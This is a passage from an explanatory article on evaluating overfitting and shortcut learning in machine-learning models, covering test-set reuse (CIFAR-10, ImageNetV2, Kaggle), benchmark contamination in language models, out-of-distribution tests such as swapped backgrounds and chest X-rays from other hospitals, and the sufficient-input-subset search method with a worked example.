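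| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

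The pattern across models suggests that a decade of tuning on the same images did not cause these large drops. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: test-set reuse, the difference between the old and new distributions, and chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point at most. If reuse explained the rest, later models should have lost the most accuracy, since researchers had tuned them against the test set for longest, and gains on the old test should have shrunk or vanished on the new one. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

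Even tiny gains on the old test could be real. In the 2018 study, Cutout, a technique that blanks out patches of the training images, raised the accuracy of one of the best CIFAR-10 networks by only 0.12 percentage points on the old test but by about 1.5 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this argument does not rule out the possibility that test-set reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. They favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. To measure how recognizable the images were, they had asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the images that belonged to a class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates,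 all with correct labels.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same exercise. So a choice that most people would consider a detail of data cleaning moved accuracy by 14 points, more than the reported drop. But the matched version, which was supposed to have removed this difference, had the largest drop of the three.

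Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a fault in the matching. About ten workers had judged each image, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their records match those of the rigged coins, but they will still land heads only about half the time on later flips. The Flickr candidates were on average less recognizable than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a filter, so a candidate with a high score was more likely to have received it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same score.

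If the explanation is right, new workers should find the matched images less recognizable than the originals, and they did. With 40 fresh judgments per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Reweighting the new images to match the originals using these better estimates reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 (with an uncertainty of 1.5) by another.

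Engstrom and colleagues do not attribute the remaining 3.6 points to either test-set reuse or other differences between the samples. Separating the two would require each model's accuracy on fresh images from the original distribution, and nobody has such images. Their result still makes it hard to attribute most of the ImageNet drop to reuse.

### Evidence from competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test of the effect of reusing a test set. It randomly divides each competition's test set into a public part, which supplies the scores that contestants see as they work, and a private part, which decides the winner. If the division is properly random, both parts come from the same distribution, so harder images can't explain a systematic gap in accuracy between them. If accuracy is systematically higher on the public part, the difference therefore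 measures adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In nearly all of the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. In a speech-recognition contest, for example, contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 examples, yet the best submissions tended to score slightly higher on the private set. Where the top submissions did show overfitting, their accuracy was typically less than one percentage point lower on the private set.

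The exceptions fit the theory. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. In a third, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a true random split. The researchers also found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so reuse probably has some effect. Kaggle contestants, unlike researchers who report results on a public benchmark, also have an incentive to guard against this effect, because the private score decides who wins.

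Reusing a test set usually causes little overfitting, even though the voting trick is so effective. Recht and colleagues suggest this is because researchers mostly build on models that improve the score, which limits how much they learn about individual test labels. Researchers also train similar networks by similar methods, so they never search most of the rules that could overfit a test set.

### Contaminated tests for language models

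Language models learn from web text, which can include benchmark questions with their answers. This contamination is a more direct threat than reuse, because the model can memorize the answers themselves. It leaves no sign in ordinary training records because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, the loss falls and the benchmark score rises just as they would if the model had improved.

*CoEval* (2026) deliberately overfitted a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by training it to memorize 200 public science questions, and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. On the memorized questions, the small model scored 100% and GPT-4o mini 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model fell to 74% and GPT-4o mini to 81%. Because GPT-4o mini lost only 3.5 points, harder questions can hardly explain the small model's 26-point fall. The reversal in ranking is less certain because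 it rests on a difference of seven questions.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published GSM1k, the best-known test of this kind on existing models. People wrote about a thousand new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little or no accuracy.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports current models' scores on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on modified versions from a companion benchmark, MaxxBench. MaxxBench changes each task's requirements or starting code and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with overfitting to familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks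 harder. As with ImageNetV2, the size of the drop cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and here there is no comparison model known not to have seen the original tasks.

Other evidence in the paper does not depend on difficulty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores programming agents with tests they cannot see. One task asks for a harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and the hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four ranges as part of its instructions, though the task never mentions them. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An automatic judge made these counts. A capable model might also guess some rules, since the ranges of choral voices are textbook knowledge. But the paper also cites a result from Schaeffer and Räuker, in which the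 newer model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it. Guessing explains this less well.

The clearest cases come from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them write past the answer. It counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input. By this measure, 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had leaked into ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which also reproduced a misspelling in one of the problems. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9.1%.

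The paper then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is a deliberately harsh lower limit, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. The published figures can also be used to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it leaked with its accuracy on those it did not.

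| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the remaining questions, except in mathematics, where the difference was about six points. The leak may have added little to its scores, or the model may have memorized the remaining questions too, without reproducing them exactly enough to meet the strict criterion. Telling these explanations apart would require newly written questions.

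The same uncertainty affects developers' own checks. *IronLLM* (2026), which introduces a compact language model, removed test questions that overlapped with its training data and found that most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points. This suggests that the overlaps it found had little effect on most scores, but paraphrased questions are harder to detect. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a test is clean either, because newly published material can repeat older material.

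When test questions have contaminated the training data, test accuracy can fall because the model is forgetting memorized answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the training data of small language models. Even one copy allowed a model to reach a lower error than the study projected for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on legitimate practice problems could then lower the test score by overwriting the memorized answers. An engineer who saw only the falling score might mistake this for overfitting.

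Reduced accuracy diagnoses overfitting only if the test data were not used in training or model selection and are as difficult as the original data. The surest way to meet both conditions is to split one collection at random before training, keep part of it private, and score the finished model on that part once. For a benchmark that is already public, the best substitute is to write a new test set and use it to score both the model in question and a model that has never seen the old benchmark.

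## Testing on data from a different source

The ruler rule described earlier scores 90% at its original clinic but 50% at a clinic where staff use rulers regardless of diagnosis. An out-of-distribution test, which scores a finished model on data from a different source, can reveal this kind of failure.

A fall in accuracy on data from a different source doesn't by itself show overfitting, though engineers often call it that. Suppose a classifier scores 98% on its training images, 90% on held-out images from the same clinics and 70% at a new clinic. Overfitting can directly account for at most the first 8 points, because the other 20 appear only when the source changes. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a study of statistics used to predict such falls, measures the drop from held-out to shifted images separately from the drop that starts at training accuracy.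 Mistaking the effect of a new source for overfitting leads to the wrong remedy. More photographs from the original clinics would help with overfitting, but they would also give the classifier more examples in which rulers predict cancer.

### Four causes of a fall

A fall in accuracy on new data can have at least four causes, and each needs its own control.

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model fitted noise in its training sample | A held-out test from the original source |
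| A cue no longer predicts the label | Two test sets that differ only in that cue |
| The new inputs are harder | People or models that never learned from the original source |
| The mix of classes has changed | Accuracy for each class, reweighted to the original mix |

A change in the class mix alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of benign lesions and 60% of malignant ones, wherever the photographs come from. Its accuracy is 91.5% at a clinic where a tenth of the lesions are malignant, but 77.5% at a cancer centre where half are. Reweighting the classes to the same proportions removes the whole difference. Medical researchers often report the AUC instead of accuracy because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so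 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To find out whether the new inputs are harder, researchers need a comparison model that wasn't trained on data from the old source. Miller and colleagues used networks trained only on ImageNet, which includes the CIFAR-10 classes, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and a later remake of its test set. Their accuracy fell on the remake, but by less than the trend for networks trained on CIFAR-10 would predict. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to explain part of the usual drop, and harder images another part. People do about equally well on the original and on such remakes, so the new images may be harder only for machines.

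A difficulty score taken from the trained networks is less useful as a control. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score and finds that out-of-distribution sets contain more confusing images, which it describes as a major source of the drop in accuracy. But the score reflects correlations that a network learned in training, including unintended ones, so it doesn't separate hard images from images with misleading cues. For example, an aeroplane photographed over the sea could count as confusing because the network associates sea with ships.

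### Why the shift has to break the cue

An out-of-distribution test can expose reliance on a cue only if the cue predicts the label less well in the new data. Suppose half the lesions at a new clinic are malignant, and a ruler appears beside a share q of the malignant ones and 1 − q of the benign ones. The ruler rule's accuracy is then q. If q is still 0.90, accuracy doesn't fall, and the test fails to expose the reliance on the ruler. If q is 0.87, the ruler rule loses three points but is still more accurate than the lesion rule. The lesion rule, whose accuracy is 0.85, does better only when q drops below that.

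*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states more generally that the unintended correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. Using unfamiliar images is not enough. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new data contain new kinds of input, from correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes.

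Colored MNIST, a simple example of correlation shift, consists of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour is strongly linked to the label, but the link reverses in some of the data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on two groups of digits with the usual link and poorly on a third with the link reversed. Adding another group with the usual link left a wide gap between the worst result and the typical one, while adding a second reversed group made the gap much smaller. Data from many sources therefore help little if a cue such as colour is linked to the label in the same way in all of them.

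An engineer can check whether a recognizable cue still predicts the label in the new data, but nobody knows what to check for when the pattern is meaningless. Good performance on a new source is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't overinterpret.

### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, contains the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage such as noise, motion blur and fog. The damaged images have the same labels and class mix as the originals, so the test mainly measures how well a classifier copes with harder inputs. The damage may destroy a delicate pixel pattern, but it need not remove the cues in the dataset. For example, a classifier may still be able to use the sky behind an aeroplane to identify it in artificial fog.

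Carter and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test ResNet18 networks trained on full images and others trained on only 5% of each image's pixels. They kept either random pixels or the pixels that a network trained on full images had chosen as best supporting its prediction.

| Pixels in training and test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | 75.1% | 20.1 |
| The 5% that best supported the prediction | 95.0% | 75.3% | 19.7 |
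| A random 5% | 51.3% | 45.2% | 6.0 |

The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C does not distinguish networks given whole images from networks given only 5% of the pixels, in which people could recognize very little. The least accurate networks had the smallest drop, but they also had less accuracy to lose. However, the network that selected the pixels also selected them in the corrupted images, using its own predictions. The selected pixels may have encoded those predictions, right and wrong, so the matching scores don't prove that the original patterns survived the corruption.

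Carter and colleagues also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with input dropout, which hides random pixels, but a higher score there doesn't by itself show that a network overinterprets less.

Good results on artificially corrupted data also do not reliably carry over to natural changes of source. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still show large gaps in accuracy on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets.

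### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test around one recognizable cue, the background of a photograph. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, contains ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They used software to cut out the object in each of the 4,050 test images and paste it onto a different background.

In a version called Mixed-Same, the new background came from another picture of the same class, so a bird might get the sky from another bird picture. In Mixed-Rand, the background came from a random class and carried no information about the label. Both versions have the same objects, class mix and pasting method, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network depends on the link between background and class. The results for two ResNet-50 networks were as follows.

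| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The networks do equally well on the original photographs, and both lose about 20 points on Mixed-Rand, but they don't rely on backgrounds to the same extent. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 points even when the background comes from the right class, so most of its drop must have causes other than the background's class, such as the marks left by cutting and pasting. The other network depends more than twice as much on the background's class, a difference that can't be seen from the original and Mixed-Rand scores alone.

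Across all the networks, the accuracy difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds less. These differences are averages over random backgrounds, but for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

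They also trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background doesn't help identify the object. It scored 17.3 points higher on the Mixed-Rand test than a network trained on the original photographs, but lower on the original test, so an engineer who looked only at the original test would have rejected it.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a cue that nobody had to paste in. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia on new images were:

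| Source of training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on a pooled test set from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 at Indiana. The table suggests that the pooled score was so high because the network could also use the hospital as a cue, and that the lower score at Indiana doesn't mean it had become worse at recognizing pneumonia. Within each training hospital, it did about as well as the network trained there alone, and at Indiana it had the highest score of the three networks.

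Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no information about their lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Within the Indiana images, knowing the hospital can't help rank one patient above another.

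Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on new internal images and at Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on new internal images but did not improve at Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the hospitals' equipment and patients differed in both versions, and only the link between hospital and disease changed.

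The evidence from Indiana has limits, however. Only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. In addition, curators labeled the Indiana images by reading the reports themselves, while software extracted most of the labels at the other two sites, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing everywhere. That could affect scores even if the images were identical.

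DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on new images from their original sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue doesn't always need data from a second source. The original test set usually contains some images in which the cue suggests the wrong label, and the engineer can measure accuracy on these separately. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups defined by each combination of label and cue.

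In the ruler example, the four groups are malignant and benign lesions, each with and without a ruler. The ruler rule is always wrong in two of them, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The lesion rule scores 85% in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is much higher, at 85%.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to recognize collapsed lungs in a dataset where many of the affected patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tubes will miss collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, including those still waiting for a diagnosis.

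Calculating worst-group accuracy, however, requires someone to think of the cue and then label it in every test image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that such labels are rarely available. They tried to get the labels with a tool that groups images by which regions influenced the classifier, but it worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The measure helps even less with meaningless patterns, which nobody can label in advance.

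Small groups also make the score unreliable. If 99% of malignant images include a ruler, a test set with 500 malignant images will contain about five without one, and misclassifying one of those five lowers the group's accuracy by 20 points. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made it hard to choose between models or tune them.

Even with good labels, the result applies only to the cue the test was built around. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best training methods on one such benchmark could do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

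### The "accuracy on the line" debate

As described earlier, Miller and colleagues mostly found that models with higher test accuracy also did better on new data. If shortcuts were a common cause of failure on new data, we might expect models with higher test accuracy to do worse there at least some of the time. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, after a standard transformation (the probit) that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a line, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line". The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as deep networks, and longer training or more data moved a model along its line.

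The exceptions were large. On Camelyon17's tissue images, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple theory of why lines appear. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates two such clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ and adds a displacement in a random direction. Then, approximately,

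Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier that scores 95% on the old source should score about 87.5% on the new one. The random displacement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction that the classifier uses.

This assumption also limits the theory. Removing a cue that a model relies on changes the data in exactly the direction that affects the model's predictions. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary chooses the displacement with knowledge of the models.

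Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the benchmarks behind this finding do not test for shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, so they consider these datasets misspecified for detecting shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events that disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic.

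Their argument would also explain a puzzling earlier result from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* used seven datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed to work across sources. With careful tuning, ordinary training did as well as the best of the special methods. We would expect this if the old cues remained useful in the new data, because a method that ignored them would lose accuracy without any benefit.

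Accuracy on the line doesn't show that harmful shortcuts are common. The same correlation can appear whether a benchmark preserves a cue that would fail elsewhere or contains no important cue of that kind. It can also appear when a cue is weaker in the new data, as the colour cue was in a Colored MNIST experiment by Sanyal and colleagues. Accuracy still rose on both sources together when the training labels were clean. The relationship broke down when networks fitted noisy labels completely, and stopping training early restored it. Overfitting and reliance on a cue are separate faults, but they can combine to cause a failure out of distribution.

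Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an algorithm, OODSelect, to search the new data for a subset on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. In one experiment, the models learned from four collections of chest X-rays and classified X-rays from a fifth as normal or abnormal. Across all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60.

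Because a search through so many possible subsets could find a pattern that arises by chance in the models used, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. They also checked some of the other causes of a fall in accuracy. The subset had almost the same share of normal X-rays as the full set (39% against 38%), so a change in that share can't explain the reversal. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain it either. The size of the effect varied widely. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of about 6% to 8% of the images.

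In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT article about the work, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation shows something weaker, that better models tended to do worse on the subset, and the best one need not come last. OODSelect also doesn't identify the cue responsible. In the X-ray data, the researchers could use medical records to show that the subset contained more patients with certain pleural conditions, but most datasets have no such records, and people may be unable to perceive some cues.

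The same subsets did not cause a reversal in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The researchers tested these models without further training, and correlations on the subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models may never have trained on either source, or they may have already seen the public datasets, in which case both tests used data from sources in their training.

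## Finding the smallest part of an input that a model needs

Nobody knows in advance which meaningless patterns to test for, so an investigator has to start from the model. One way is to take an image that a network classifies with high confidence and search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the confidence high when the rest of the image is masked. In a medical image, those pixels might show a lesion, which a doctor would also use as evidence, or they might be specks scattered along the border, in which a person would see no evidence for the classification.

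### The search procedure

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) called such a set a sufficient input subset (SIS) and gave a procedure for finding one. The same four researchers later used this procedure to study overinterpretation.

Let f(x) be the network's confidence in its predicted class for an image x, and let x_S be the same image with every pixel outside the set S masked. S is a sufficient input subset (SIS) if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the investigator chooses, and no smaller subset of S meets that threshold.

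Trying every set is hopeless, since a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore 2^1024 possible sets. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even with a fixed masking value. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Guaranteeing a set anywhere near the smallest size is also intractable, so the SIS procedure takes a shortcut:

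1. Choose a value to stand for a missing pixel, usually the average over the dataset.
2. Starting from the full image, try masking each visible pixel in turn. Permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and repeat until no pixels are visible. This is backward selection, and it ranks the pixels from least to most important.
3. Starting from the fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the first SIS.
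4. Mask that subset for good and search the remaining pixels in the same way. Stop when the remaining pixels together no longer reach τ.

The ranking continues until every pixel is masked because confidence can drop below τ and then recover as more pixels disappear. It uses backward selection, which starts from the full image, because pixels can matter jointly. If a network responds only when two particular pixels are both present, adding either one alone to an empty image doesn't raise confidence, but masking either one while both are visible lowers it.

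Every pixel in the resulting subset is needed to reach the threshold τ. Masking the last restored pixel drops the confidence below τ, because otherwise the restoration would have stopped earlier. Masking any other pixel in the subset instead would leave the confidence no higher, because the last restored pixel was the one whose masking reduced confidence least at that point in the ranking.

A smaller subset may still exist elsewhere in the image. Suppose pixel a gives a confidence of 0.91 by itself, while pixels u and v together give 0.99 whether or not pixel a is visible. Masking pixel a leaves the confidence at 0.99, so backward selection masks it first and returns u and v. It finds pixel a only in the second search, although pixel a is the smaller subset. Reported sizes are therefore upper limits on the smallest possible size.

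The procedure can find meaningful evidence. In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues applied it to 422 networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The subsets it found resembled the known binding patterns more closely than the subsets found by competing methods did. Carter and colleagues also compared two networks that recognized handwritten digits about equally well. For the digit 4, one network needed only connected strokes from a small part of the digit, while the other used pixels throughout it.

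### A worked example

Suppose an image has four pixels: b at the border, o and p on the object, and n in the background. Each variable is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the network's confidence is

σ(−1 + 4b + 2o + 2p + 0.5n),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The threshold τ is 0.9, which requires a score of about 2.2. The two searches run as follows.

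| Search | Visible pixels | Score | Confidence | Next to mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | b, o, p, n | 7.5 | 0.999 | n |
| First | b, o, p | 7.0 | 0.999 | o (tied with p) |
| First | b, p | 5.0 | 0.993 | p |
| First | b | 3.0 | 0.953 | b |
| Second | o, p, n | 3.5 | 0.971 | n |
| Second | o, p | 3.0 | 0.953 | o (tied with p) |
| Second | p | 1.0 | 0.731 | p |

In the first search, the procedure masks b, the border pixel, last, so it restores b first. This pixel alone gives a confidence of 0.953, so the first subset is {b}. With b permanently masked, the other three pixels still give 0.971, so the procedure searches again. Restoring p gives only 0.731, and adding o raises this to 0.953, so the second subset is {o, p}. The remaining pixel, n, gives only 0.378, so the procedure stops.

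The object's pixels support the same answer as the border, with the same confidence. An investigator who stopped after the first search might miss this and conclude that this network classifies by the border and ignores the object.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

A set of pixels is sufficient if the network keeps its decision when only those pixels are visible. It is necessary if the network changes its decision when only those pixels are masked. In the example, neither {b} nor {o, p} is necessary, since masking either one leaves a confidence of 0.971. Masking b and o together lowers the confidence to 0.818, below the threshold, so {b, o} is necessary. It is also sufficient, because it contains b, which is sufficient by itself.

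*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter definition of necessity. Masking the set must bring the output close to its value when the whole input is masked, which is 0.269 in the example. Masking b and o doesn't bring the output close to that value, but masking b, o and p does, at 0.378. According to the paper, a sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the rest of the input also contains important features.

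In the CIFAR-10 experiments on overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues found only one sufficient subset of pixels for each image. These subsets show that a few pixels can be enough for the network to classify an image, but they don't show whether the network would also have recognized the object without those pixels.

The difference can be large in real networks. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, used ReX, a search tool that ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence on the label. On average, about 4% of an image was enough for three networks to give the original label. A set of pixels that was also necessary for the label and reproduced the original confidence took up about 53% of the image.

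Part of that 53% is included to lower the confidence. In a photograph of a washbasin, a sufficient and necessary set gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the 0.6 for the whole photograph. The search then had to add pixels until the confidence came back down. The smallest set that kept the label "washbasin" had a confidence of only 0.04, so keeping the label can be a very weak requirement.

A sufficient set of pixels can also stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a network classified as a ladybug, the same label it gave the full photograph. When they restored a few more pixels, the network classified the image as a newt. A subset therefore shows how the network responds to those pixels against a blank background, but the network's response to the full image may have other causes.

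### Larger images

Backward selection is slow because it tries every remaining pixel at every step. For p pixels, it runs the network p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 times. That is 524,800 runs for a CIFAR-10 image, which took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds. A 299 × 299 ImageNet image has 89,401 pixels and needs about 4 billion runs. Even at the CIFAR-10 speed, that would take roughly three to five days.

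Their faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, replaces the trials with a gradient, which measures how the confidence would respond to a slight change in each pixel's mask. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every pixel. The procedure masks the 100 pixels whose masking should reduce confidence least, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until every pixel is masked. It then restores the groups in reverse order, as before. One picture takes about 900 gradient evaluations, and they could process 32 pictures in one or two minutes.

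The estimate is rough because the slope describes the effect of a slight change, while the procedure masks each pixel completely. It also ignores how the 100 pixels in a group affect one another. The resulting subset may therefore be larger than the one the full search would find. The subset is still sufficient, because the procedure runs the network on the masked image and checks that the confidence reaches τ.

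### How small the subsets are

On CIFAR-10, at a threshold of 99% confidence, the average subset was between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image for the three network designs, or about 22 to 26 pixels. These averages cover only the test images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence from the full image.

One possible explanation is that the networks reach 99% confidence too easily. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the answers they give with 99% confidence are right less than 99% of the time. Carter and colleagues calibrated the networks, rescaling their outputs to match their accuracy more closely, and repeated the search.

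| Network | Average subset | Images | Average subset after calibration | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 7,829 | 2.9% | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 8,596 | 3.5% | 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 9,048 | 8.3% | 23 |

Overconfidence explains little of the effect in the two ResNets. The calibrated VGG16 reached 99% confidence on only 23 images, too few to conclude much about that network.

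The networks were also more confident on the best 5% of the pixels than on the whole image, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of "severe overinterpretation". However, the search tends to raise confidence by itself, because at each step it keeps the pixels that leave confidence highest.

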